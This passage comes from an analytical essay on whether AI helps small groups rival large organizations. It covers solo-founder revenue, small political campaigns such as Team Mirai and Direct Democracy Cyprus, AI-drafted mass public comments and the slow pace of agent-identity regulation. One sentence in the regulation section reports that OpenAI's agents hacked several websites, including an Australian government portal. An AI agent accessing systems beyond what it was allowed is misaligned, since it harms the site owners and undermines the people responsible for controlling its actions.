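Carey reported that median revenue in the first six months of solo-founded companies on Atlas fell by 23 percent in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19 percent. Top-tenth revenue was 34 times the median in 2021 and 61 times the median in 2025. If these figures all use the same measure, the ratio was about 39 in 2024 (61 × 0.77 ÷ 1.19), so most of the increase happened between 2024 and 2025.

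The median can fall without anyone doing worse, because AI may have drawn in people who wouldn't otherwise have started a company. Suppose 100 founders earn $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $100,000. The median is about $50,000, and the top tenth starts at $91,000. If 50 newcomers who earn nothing join them, the median drops to about $25,000, while the top tenth, now 15 founders, starts at $86,000.

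Weak newcomers therefore lower both figures. Revenue at the top rose anyway, so some solo founders probably earned more than their predecessors.

The gains may also extend beyond a few top earners. After two years, solo startups whose products depend on AI models had almost twice the revenue of other solo startups. The advantage ran from about the 50th to the 95th percentile and nearly vanished at the 99th, whereas Carey had expected a handful of big successes to account for it. These startups launched in 2022 and 2023, however, and more capable founders may have chosen AI products.

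Many founders still earn almost nothing. A corporate trainer interviewed in 虎嗅网's *跟风“一人公司* (2026) had come across 50 or 60 one-person AI companies in China. The trainer said about 20 percent of them covered their owners' living costs, and fewer than 10 percent matched their owners' former salaries. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the worry that AI makes products easy to copy as well as to build.

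The leveling hypothesis would hold even if only a few small groups came to match large organizations and most failed. The Atlas ratios can't show whether that is happening because they don't come with dollar amounts. If the median founder earned $500 in six months, a founder with 61 times as much earned $30,500, an ordinary wage. The ratios also compare small groups only with each other. By the end of the second year, top-tenth startups with several founders had 53 percent more revenue than top-tenth solo startups, but that doesn't show whether either kind was gaining on a company of a thousand people.

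Large companies also buy some of the successful businesses. Maor Shlomo launched Base44, a tool for building apps, in February 2025, and it brought in nearly $1.5 million within a month. By June he had sold it to the website company Wix for $80 million. He told Nolan that he needed Wix's expertise in consumer marketing to grow further. The sale gave Wix the product, as the parity hypothesis would predict.

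### Nonemployers' share of GDP

The most quoted statistic on solo businesses, their share of the US economy, is wrong by a factor of about three. The Census Bureau wrote in 2025 that nonemployers' receipts of $1.7 trillion made up about 6.8 percent of the 2022 economy, and Nolan, among others, repeated the figure as a share of GDP. In 2026 the bureau put the 2023 figure at 6.4 percent. Both percentages compare receipts, which are revenue before expenses, with GDP, which measures value added.

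Tax data allow a rough correction. Tran (2026) reported in *Is the rise of self-employment a positive sign for the economy?* that nonemployers' net income averages about 30 percent of receipts. Thirty percent of $1.8 trillion is $540 billion, or about 1.9 percent of GDP in 2023. The actual share is somewhat higher, because value added includes interest and depreciation, which owners deduct when calculating net income. If those came to another 10 percent of receipts, the share would be about 2.6 percent. It would be higher still if owners understate their income to the tax office.

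The same correction lowers the figures for individual businesses. Average receipts were about $63,000, which leaves the owner roughly $20,000 at a 30 percent margin. Close to five million Americans run solo businesses with revenue above $100,000, according to Emily Glassberg Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, who spoke in Collison's talk *Indexing the economy*. At the same margin, a business with $100,000 in revenue leaves its owner $30,000.

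The uncorrected ratio is still somewhat useful for tracking change if the bureau's error is the same every year. It fell from 6.8 percent in 2022 to 6.4 percent in 2023, even though the number of nonemployers grew. Rounding and later revisions to GDP may explain part of the fall, but the ratio doesn't show one-person businesses gaining on the rest of the economy in 2023. Official figures for the years when agents became capable take the longest to arrive.

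## Political campaigns won by small teams

A seat in parliament or a blocked regulation is more direct evidence of power than a firm's revenue, because it affects people who never chose to deal with the group behind it. But such wins are rare and have many causes, so an analyst who collects only the impressive ones can find a trend where there is none.

### A definition that a campaign can fail

An analyst could count a campaign as a win for a small group only if it meets three conditions.

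1. It produced a binding result, such as a seat, a ballot measure, or a rule that officials changed or dropped. Petitions, followers and good polls don't count.
2. Public records show who did the work and what it cost, and no more than 50 people did it, including contractors, candidates and regular volunteers.
3. Similar results used to take far more people or money. The analyst writes down beforehand what winners of the same office typically employed and spent before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

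The third condition excludes a seat on a village council, which one energetic person could always win.

Votes are hard to fake because most democracies count secret ballots in front of observers from rival parties, who gain by exposing fraud. Buying votes is expensive. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, the 1.5 million votes that put Japan's Team Mirai into parliament in 2025 would have cost $30 million, about 25 times what the party spent that year. Close races are easier to steal because fewer votes can change the result. According to Politis' *Direct Democracy Enters Parliament with Four Seats*, a new party in Cyprus won one of its seats in 2026 by five votes.

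A campaign can easily make its team look smaller than it is by calling its staff volunteers or letting a friendly company pay for the advertising, and officials often check very little. Politis' *Audit Exposes Gaps in Campaign Spending Oversight* describes an audit of Cyprus's 2024 municipal elections that found missing or insufficient evidence of spending for 51 percent of candidates. The auditors examined only €346,004 of the €1.21 million that candidates declared. The auditor-general called it "practically impossible" to identify all election expenses, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit report exposes election spending breaches in 2024 municipal polls* (2026).

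Penalties there are also low. The €30,000 spending limit for parliamentary candidates covers only the last three months before the vote, and the fine equals the excess, according to Politis' *Parliamentary Candidates Under Scrutiny* (2026). A candidate who overspends by €20,000 with a 30 percent chance of detection faces an expected fine of €6,000. That makes overspending 30 percent more expensive, which may not deter someone who badly wants to win.

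### Team Mirai

The best-documented case is Team Mirai ("Team Future"), which the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded in May 2025. The 2024 figures below come from Schneier on Security's *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026), the 2025 votes from *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data*, and the 2026 result from Asia Times (2026).

| Election | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
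| Governor of Tokyo, 2024 (Anno as an independent) | Over 150,000 | Fifth of 56 candidates |
| Upper house, July 2025 | 1,517,890 (2.6%) | 1 seat, for Anno |
| Lower house, February 2026 | 3.97 million (6.9%) | 11 of 465 seats |

The party's accounts for 2025 came out on November 27, 2026. 日本時事新聞's *チームみらい本部、初の収支報告で支出1億8619万円 ネット広告に4096万円* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, puts headquarters spending at ¥186.2 million (about $1.2 million). Staff pay was ¥34.6 million, which would cover about nine people from May to December, assuming each earned ¥6 million a year. The party also paid ¥45 million in election deposits, which AI can't reduce.

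Online advertising cost ¥41.0 million, or 22 percent of spending. Systems and servers listed under research cost ¥3.4 million, and part of the ¥2.4 million spent on supplies also went to computing. Computing was therefore at most about 3 percent of spending, though staff and volunteers also worked on the software.

Whether Team Mirai was a small group depends on how many active volunteers it had. Its paid staff and candidates probably numbered well under 50, but 1,657 people paid membership dues in 2025, and the accounts don't show how many of them worked regularly on the campaign. The 2026 campaign may have been larger. The accounts for that year will appear about 21 months after the election if they follow the same schedule.

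Team Mirai's result also looks less impressive beside one from before modern AI. The former actor Taro Yamamoto founded the party Reiwa Shinsengumi in April 2019. It raised a little over ¥400 million in donations and won two upper house seats that July, which is about ¥200 million per seat, close to Team Mirai's ¥186 million. Reiwa then grew into a more ordinary party, whose headquarters spent ¥1.31 billion in 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *旧れいわ新選組本部、2025年の収入は14億円で48％増 宣伝事業費1.7倍* (2026).

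Team Mirai wasn't unusually cheap by 2025 standards either. The table also includes the Conservative Party of Japan, using data from 日本時事新聞's *日本保守党本部、2025年の支出は4億8258万円で6割増 宣伝事業費が15.5倍に* (2026), and Ishin, an established party, using data from 日本時事新聞's *日本維新の会本部、2025年の支出は41億円で25％減 宣伝事業費は13.6億円* (2026). The figure for Sanseito, a far-right party founded in 2020, comes from the article on Team Mirai.

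| Party | Headquarters spending, 2025 | Upper house seats won, July 2025 | Spending per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanseito | ¥1,353 million | 14 | ¥97 million |
| Team Mirai | ¥186 million | 1 | ¥186 million |
| Conservative Party | ¥483 million | 2 | ¥241 million |
| Ishin | ¥4,092 million | 7 | ¥585 million |

These figures flatter newcomers, because an established party's headquarters also supports its sitting legislators and local branches all year.

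AI saved Team Mirai some work. In 2025 its "AI Anno" system gave 24,309 answers about policy and handled 1,350 phone calls. If each answer would have taken a volunteer five minutes, the answers alone saved about 2,000 hours, or the work of six full-time people for two months. That is a real help to a staff of nine, but far less than the work of hundreds of people. By early 2026 the party's chatbot had received nearly 39,000 questions (The Star, *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan*, 2026, reprinted from the *New York Times*), or about one for every 100 votes.

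AI may have helped Anno more as a campaign subject than as a tool. He drew attention by using it conspicuously, and he campaigned for self-driving buses and chatbots in government. In an August 2026 interview with HuffPost Korea, he described publishing his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers edit code together, and revising it during the campaign after citizens suggested changes. Voters could have liked this openness without caring how the software worked.

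Analysts quoted in The Star said the party also succeeded because it opposed suspending the consumption tax on food while other parties embraced the idea. Discontent with older parties also helped other newcomers. Sanseito won 12.55 percent of the vote in 2025 and 15 lower house seats in 2026. La Brèche's *Japon : le parti Sanseitō ou la menace d'une bascule populiste* (2026) quotes a sociologist who attributes Sanseito's support to dissatisfied people, many of whom had rarely voted.

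The results depended heavily on electoral rules. Anno received 150,000 votes in Tokyo, a little over 2 percent of the total, but lost because only one candidate can win a race for governor. A year later, 2.6 percent of the vote was enough to win a seat under proportional representation, which also produced all 11 seats in 2026.

The party has gained some power, but not as much as a large organization has. Anno said in Jiji Press' *INTERVIEW: Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested* that he wanted 21 seats in the lower house and 11 in the upper, the minimum for submitting bills without support from other lawmakers. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2025) allotted Team Mirai ¥48 million in public subsidies for 2025 and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party ¥13.2 billion, more than 270 times as much. Team Mirai doesn't plan to close the gap quickly. It will limit its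 candidates in the spring 2027 local elections, according to Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026).

### Fidias Panayiotou and Direct Democracy

Fidias Panayiotou, a Cypriot YouTuber, won 19.36 percent of the vote and one of Cyprus's six seats in the 2024 European Parliament election, according to the European Parliament. No party backed him, and ABC News' *2 political outliers claim seats in European Parliament* reported that he took no political positions and made no promises. But before entering politics he had millions of followers and earned about €100,000 a month, according to Cyprus Mail's *Fidias claims entering politics cost him billions* (2026).

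He then founded a party, Direct Democracy Cyprus, whose supporters use an app to verify their identity and vote on how its legislators should act. In the parliamentary election of May 2026, it won 20,159 votes (5.4 percent) and 4 of 56 seats, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation. Politis gives the party 21,700 votes, but that was the total for ALMA, another new party.

Fidias had won about 71,000 votes two years earlier, so the party kept fewer than a third of them. The two elections differ, since voters often use European elections to protest. But the personal votes also suggest that much of the support was for him rather than the party. He received 5,108 in Nicosia, while Yiannis Laouris, who took the seat when Fidias chose to stay in the European Parliament, received 1,700 (Politis' *Fidias Panayiotou stays in European Parliament*).

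Celebrity and social media explain this case better than AI does. *The 2024 European elections in Cyprus and the rise of the YouTuber* (Triga and Ioannidis, 2025) also points to mistrust of institutions and weakening ties between voters and parties. Ioannidis separately noted that the two largest parties' combined share of the vote fell from 68.7 percent in 2001 to 51.0 percent in 2026. Electoral rules also helped, because a party needs only 3.6 percent of the vote to enter parliament, according to *Parliamentary elections in the Republic of Cyprus*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM.

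The app may have replaced some of the work of local branches. More than 16,000 people used it in March 2026 to choose the party's candidates. But tallying votes online doesn't require AI, and the party's 56 candidates alone put it over the limit of 50 people.

New parties were winning seats in Cyprus before AI became widespread, and the number entering parliament at each election has not jumped since. Two parties that hadn't stood in the previous election won seats in 2016, one in 2021 and two in 2026. The earlier newcomers were led by established politicians, which makes Fidias more unusual.

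### Călin Georgescu's zero budget

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, declared zero spending on his campaign for president of Romania. He came first in the first round on November 24, 2024, with 23 percent of the vote, though most polls had put him below 10 percent.

On December 4 Romania's president released intelligence documents alleging that about 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu had become very active two weeks before the vote. The documents also alleged that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI. Georgescu denied wrongdoing.

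The documents did not prove who directed the campaign or how much AI contributed. Paid influencers and coordinated accounts existed long before language models. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, cautioned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. The Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a large established party running its own candidate, had paid for part of the online campaign that helped Georgescu. If so, Georgescu's apparent one-man success relied partly on a large organization's money, perhaps without that organization's consent.

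When Romania repeated the election in May 2025 without Georgescu, the nationalist George Simion won 41 percent of the vote in the first round but lost the runoff. Many voters were discontented and evidently wanted a candidate of this kind, regardless of those TikTok accounts.

Georgescu's campaign doesn't meet the definition, because it produced no binding result and the records don't show the size of the team. The campaign declared no spending, so an analyst who relied on declared figures would have calculated a cost of zero per vote and called it the most efficient campaign in modern European history.

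### How one funder can look like thousands of citizens

Groups can also change rules without winning an election. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. The agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, at least three said they hadn't written them.

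In such a campaign, a funder might hire a consultant, who gives the platform a list of residents and a few arguments. The platform contacts the residents and drafts a letter for each one who responds, changing the wording and personal details. If writing a letter costs a tenth of a cent, 20,000 letters cost $20. The agency then receives thousands of letters with different names and text, so it can't detect the campaign by its usual method of looking for identical letters.

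Not all of this is deceptive. A resident who reads an AI-drafted letter, agrees with it and sends it has expressed a real opinion. Someone who clicks a button without reading the letter has expressed a weaker one, and someone whose name was used without permission has expressed none. The three denials show that names may have been used without permission, but three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

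A small random check could do better. If 5 percent of the letters were unauthorized, contacting 60 of the people named would find at least one such letter 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), assuming everyone replied.

Campaigns like this were possible before AI, which has made them cheaper and harder to recognize. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal rule about internet service were fake. Broadband companies had funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, at about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old student had submitted another 7.7 million using invented names. Officials could not have told the student's comments from the industry's by reading them.

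Neither case is good evidence for leveling. The commission adopted the position the broadband companies wanted, and it had probably made up its mind already. In California the board blocked the rules, but manufacturers and the region's gas utility also opposed them, and several members worried about costs to households. An analyst who doesn't know who paid the consultant can't tell whether a small group defeated a government agency or a large company acted through a small group.

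Team Mirai's own platform for comments on bills has a related weakness, since one person can submit many opinions. Anno told HuffPost Korea that the party plans to connect the platform to Japan's national identity system.

### Large organizations in the 2026 midterms

Large political organizations are using the same tools with far more money. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections, and that about 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The $187 million is nearly 700 times what Team Mirai spent on all its online advertising in 2025.

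Campaigns spend money on showing ads to voters, and AI does little to lower that cost. Suppose the cost of making an ad falls from $50,000 to $500. A small campaign with $100,000 makes one ad, and a large one with $10 million makes ten.

| | Small campaign's money for airtime | Large campaign's money for airtime | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | $9,500,000 | 190 |
| With AI | $99,500 | $9,995,000 | 100 |

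The small campaign doubles its airtime, while the large one gains only 5 percent. This leveling has a limit. Even if ads cost nothing to make, the large campaign could still buy 100 times as much airtime, because it has 100 times as much money.

The midterm figures don't show whether small campaigns gained on large ones. A total for AI-generated ads doesn't measure how small campaigns' share of all advertising changed. Both parties are large, so the 90 percent may reflect one party's willingness to use AI rather than its size. An analyst who counts employees can also misjudge the "affiliated groups." A political committee with three staff and $50 million from one donor gets its power from the donor's money, even though its headcount makes it look like a small group with extraordinary reach. Spending also doesn't show whether the ads won any votes.

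### What one or two wins can show

Small outsider campaigns occasionally won before AI, so a few would win even if AI had changed nothing. In 2010 the comedian Jón Gnarr's Best Party took 6 of the 15 seats on Reykjavik's city council. A year later the Pirate Party, whose members included many programmers, won 8.9 percent of the vote and 15 seats in Berlin's state parliament.

Suppose that one in 200 small-team campaigns of a certain kind won before AI, and that an analyst follows 200 new ones. The expected number of wins is then one. If the campaigns are independent, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, puts the chance of at least one win at 63 percent and of at least two at 26 percent. Now suppose that, if AI helps small teams, it triples the rate, so that the expected number is three. For *k* wins, the likelihood ratio is

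(3*ᵏ* × e⁻³) ÷ (1*ᵏ* × e⁻¹) = 3*ᵏ* × e⁻².

An analyst who starts with a 20 percent belief that AI has tripled the rate should then update it as follows.

| Wins among 200 campaigns | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 48% |
| 4 | 11 | 73% |
| 5 | 33 | 89% |

If AI had tripled the rate, there would be three wins on average. Two wins therefore hardly change the belief that it has, and a single win should weaken that belief, even though a newspaper would probably report it as proof of a new era.

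These numbers can't be interpreted without counting the losing campaigns. Two wins in 20 attempts would be remarkable, but two in 2,000 would be below the old rate. Losing campaigns are easy to overlook, such as that of the British businessman who stood for parliament in 2024 as "AI Steve" and got 179 votes. Anno's defeat in Tokyo also counts as a loss, even though it made him well known enough to win later.

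Analysts have to avoid counting one win many times. Team Mirai's 14 candidates in 2026 shared a leader, a brand and a manifesto, so their 11 seats count as one successful campaign. Treating each candidate as an independent campaign would give a misleading success rate of 79 percent.

The more campaigns an analyst tracks, the smaller the increase in the win rate that can be distinguished from chance. Keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5 percent requires at least four wins in 200 campaigns, a rate of 2 percent, which is four times the base rate of 0.5 percent. With 1,000 campaigns, ten wins are enough, a rate of 1 percent, or twice the base rate. The larger sample is also more likely to detect a real increase. If AI has tripled the win rate, 200 campaigns have a 35 percent chance of reaching the threshold, compared with 93 percent for 1,000.

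The one-in-200 rate is invented. To replace it, researchers would have to count the small campaigns in old candidate lists and finance reports, including the forgotten ones. Each type of contest also needs its own rate, because a newcomer can win a seat under proportional representation much more easily than a governorship.

### A register of attempts

Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials, since researchers tended to publish the successes. In 2005, leading medical journals began to refuse trials unless they had been registered before enrolling patients. Political researchers could likewise keep a public register of campaigns for each election and close it before voting starts.

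An entry would give the office or rule at stake, the names of the organizers and funders, the number of people on the campaign, the budget, and the work AI does in place of staff. It would also state what comparable winning campaigns used to need. The organizers would update the team size and budget figures after the vote, and researchers would check them against official accounts once those are published.

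A purely voluntary register would soon become misleading, because only confident campaigns would sign up, or someone might enter a thousand fake ones. Researchers should instead draw a random sample from the official list of candidates and ask everyone in it the same questions. Getting on the ballot already costs money (a district candidate for Japan's upper house must deposit ¥3 million, for example), so sham entries would be expensive. The sample should include large campaigns too, so that researchers can tell whether small ones are catching up with them or only improving in absolute terms.

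Researchers need a different list for comment campaigns, because the organizers may prefer to stay hidden. Regulators publish proposed rules before deciding on them, so researchers could record every proposal when its comment period opens, note which side each large organization supports, and contact a random sample of commenters before the final vote.

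## The pace of identity and agent regulation

Officials may notice that small groups have gained a new kind of power before statisticians can measure it. Bank supervisors and election officials who hear about fake customers or fake voices can respond by tightening identity checks, so the speed of rule-making might reveal gains that small groups would rather hide. On January 21, 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call, arranged by the political consultant Steve Kramer, in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that the law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. Even without news of the calls, the ruling would have suggested that imitating a president had become easy.

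### From pressure to a rule

The inference from fast rule-making to small groups' power needs four premises.

1. Small groups that gain power put pressure on institutions, for example through fraud or a flood of applications.
2. Institutions under that pressure tighten their rules.
3. They seldom tighten them for other reasons.
4. The new rules don't quickly take away the power that prompted them.

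Small groups put pressure on officials to regulate mainly when they deceive people or do damage. A ten-person accounting firm that wins clients from a 500-person rival gives no regulator a reason to check anyone's identity. The pace of regulation can therefore be some evidence of small groups' power to disrupt or impersonate, but it is little evidence of their power to produce or build wealth. Large organizations cause alarm too. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. A government that restricted agents because of that would be reacting to one of the best-funded companies in the world rather than to a small group.

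Pressure doesn't always lead to quick rules, either. A legislature writing a law from scratch usually needs years. The FCC took 18 days because it only had to interpret a 1991 law, and it had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls two months before Kramer's calls.

The weakest premise is that officials seldom tighten rules for other reasons. They also do it to protect children, to get publicity, or at the urging of large companies. Most of the evidence suggests that state bans on legal personhood for AI had other causes too, though they look like a response to agents. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 US states since 2022 and laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's law came before ChatGPT. It also denied personhood to animals and "environmental entities", and the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal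 rights. Some sponsors of later bills have given religious reasons, and Wisconsin's lawmakers considered whether an AI could marry. New bills came faster from 2025, so chatbots and agents may have prompted some of them.

Tighter rules can also reduce the power of small groups, as well as being a sign of it. If complying with an identity rule costs any firm $200,000 a year, that is $40,000 per person in a firm of five and $200 per person in a firm of a thousand. An analyst who sees the rule take effect might raise the estimate of small groups' power just as that power begins to fall. It is safer to treat a rule as evidence about the period before it took effect, and to compare places that adopted it with places that didn't.

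### Stage, scope, strictness and time

An analyst could record four things about each rule.

- **Stage:** 1 for a proposal, 2 for adoption, 3 once the rule is in force, and 4 after the first penalty. Guidance stays at 0 however detailed it is, because ignoring it carries no penalty.
- **Scope:** the share of the relevant companies, accounts or payments that the rule covers.
- **Strictness:** 1 if people must declare who they are, 2 if someone must verify it, and 3 if the rule forbids the activity or blocks anyone who fails the check.
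- **Time:** the number of months from a triggering incident to the date the rule became binding.

Stage and strictness are rankings, so multiplying them into a single index would be meaningless. The time from incident to rule depends heavily on which incident the analyst picks, so the analyst should pick it before looking up the rule's date. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, part of a public tracker, already classifies each policy step by instrument, level and branch of government, so researchers would mostly need to add the scope, the strictness and the incident.

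A signpost might be that, within two years of a named incident, three large economies have rules in force that require every agent that can spend money to have a verified owner. The numbers are illustrative.

### An ownership rule that went backward

The US rule on beneficial ownership (who really owns or controls a company) went through most of these stages and was then reversed. The Corporate Transparency Act made companies report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). It exempted most companies with more than 20 full-time employees and more than $5 million in sales, so it applied mainly to small ones.

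| Date | What happened | Stage for US companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | Senators introduced an early version | 1 |
| April 2016 | The Panama Papers exposed the hidden owners of offshore companies | 1 |
| January 2021 | Congress passed the law | 2 |
| January 2024 | Companies had to start reporting | 3 |
| March 2025 | FinCEN exempted US companies | 0 |
| August 2026 | FinCEN made the exemption permanent | 0 |

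The dates from 2021 on come from BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations* and Weber and Issar's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (2026).

The scope was very wide at first, since FinCEN had expected about 32 million companies to report. Strictness scored only 1, because FinCEN didn't verify what companies filed. If the Panama Papers were the trigger, the law took 57 months and a binding duty to report took 93. But senators had proposed much the same thing eight years before the Panama Papers, so the leak can't be the whole explanation.

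The rule apparently never reached stage 4 for US companies. Court challenges disrupted enforcement, and FinCEN then declined to penalize US citizens or domestic companies, according to Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*. The law firm thinks this may not be the end, and the act has not been repealed. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million eight months after his calls, but the fine was for falsifying the caller ID, which was already illegal. A first penalty may therefore show little about a new rule unless the analyst checks which law it was for.

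The reversal doesn't fit the idea that officials were increasingly worried about small groups. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents it as relieving millions of small businesses of a burdensome duty. A small-business association had sued to overturn the law, so small firms arguably won, though through a large lobby. FinCEN will also delete what US persons have already reported. The database was never open to the public, but officials could have used it to find out whether 200 small companies had the same owner.

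### Why counting bills misleads

AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* shows how easily a count of laws can go wrong. Its headline refers to nineteen states, but the text lists nineteen bills, at least two of them from Idaho. One of the Idaho bills is about generative AI in schools. Another bill on the list narrows the definition of a large developer in New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI. The total therefore counts a law that reduces the reach of regulation the same way as one that expands it.

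Trackers also differ in which subjects they leave out. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) excludes bills on insurance, deepfakes and election interference, among others. Those are some of the areas where small groups are most likely to alarm legislators.

Even counts on one narrow subject disagree. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found personhood bills or laws in at least nine states in June, and AI Frontiers found them in 12 in September. The difference doesn't show that three more states joined over the summer, when most state legislatures aren't in session. The June article lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had signed it in the spring. The legislative calendar also distorts counts over the year, because most state legislatures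 convene in January and lawmakers then file hundreds of bills.

### What was binding in December 2026

| Measure | Kind | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| EU digital identity wallet | Law | Member states, which have to offer one |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Planned demonstration | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance | Nobody |
| China's Implementation Opinions on agents | Policy document | Mainly the agencies that will write detailed rules |
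| China's standard for connecting agents | National standard | Probably nobody, unless another rule requires it |
| AI personhood bans | Laws in four US states | Mostly judges |
| US beneficial ownership reporting | Rule, now much narrower | Foreign companies registered in the US |

The EU wallet is a phone app for proving one's identity and storing official documents. Every member state has to offer one by December 24, 2026, though residents won't have to use it. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that only three of the 27 states were offering one. A Latvian official now expects the wallet in the first half of 2027 and says practically no country will meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission proposed the wallet in June 2021, before ChatGPT, so it can't have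 been a response to AI agents, though it could later help tie an agent to a verified person.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST is still consulting. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project to apply identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and the project was still only planned in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project is about agents in enterprise settings. It could help a company track its own agents, but it wouldn't expose five people posing as 500 customers.

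Singapore published its guidance in January. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. The guidance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A score of 0 for guidance therefore doesn't mean that agents operate outside the law.

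China has moved fastest. On May 8 three government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes as guidelines. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the document separates decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions an agent may make alone. Agents in sensitive sectors would face filing requirements, testing and recalls, while office and entertainment agents would rely mostly on self-assessment and platform rules. Officials are also instructed to "explore" platforms where agents would register and get a digital identity. These platforms would be a state-backed counterpart to blockchain agent registries.

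A seven-part national standard followed on June 26, with one part on identity codes for agents (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). Security guidelines came out on July 1 (Digital Policy Alert), and an industry pact on personal data came later that month (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). In November, 20 organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a broader pact with eight measures (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026).

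A government might produce five documents in six months because it is under pressure or because it wants more agents. According to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the magazine Caixin interprets the Implementation Opinions as supporting a target of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027. Agents from different companies can't do business with each other until they can identify each other, so identity codes help meet that target whether or not small groups are gaining power. Large companies also helped write the pacts and may prefer trust systems that suit them.

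The four personhood laws, by contrast, are binding but change little. AI systems already had no legal rights, so the laws have little immediate effect beyond stopping judges from recognizing any, according to AI Frontiers. Some newer bills are more detailed. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, for example, would bar AI from owning property or holding corporate office. But the laws don't settle whether agents can run a company that people own. Five people can still own a company and let agents do the work, so a personhood ban scores 3 for strictness but covers almost none of what small groups do with agents.

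### No pressure, no capacity or no will

Slow rulemaking may mean that small groups are putting no pressure on officials, or that officials lack the capacity or the will to respond.

The EU wallet has been delayed mostly by a lack of capacity. Member states are legally required to provide it by a set date, but Daily Baltic reported that the Commission was still developing the certification requirements and that Latvia was still working on regulations and procurement. The causes of other delays are less clear. Mills (2026) reported in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Regulators may have needed more time, or businesses may have lobbied for the delay.

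In the United States, political will seems to matter more. On November 19, 2026, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as saying "globalist" instead of "robust". Opposition to globalist regulation might concern only international rules, so an analyst should check a recording before treating the speech as evidence about domestic ones.

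The same Bloomberg report describes a new US Commerce Department rule requiring licenses for advanced AI chips at data centers in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. The department issued it amid an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. The government can evidently restrict AI quickly when it is worried about China, so the lack of a federal identity rule for agents is hard to explain by limited capacity alone. Officials may also see no problem to solve.

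Slow regulation has many possible explanations, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether small groups are gaining power. Suppose rules come slowly 60 percent of the time when small groups are gaining power and 75 percent of the time when they aren't. An analyst who starts with a 20 percent estimate that they are gaining power should lower it to 17 percent after seeing slow rules or raise it to 29 percent after seeing fast ones.

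### Real laws and cheap announcements

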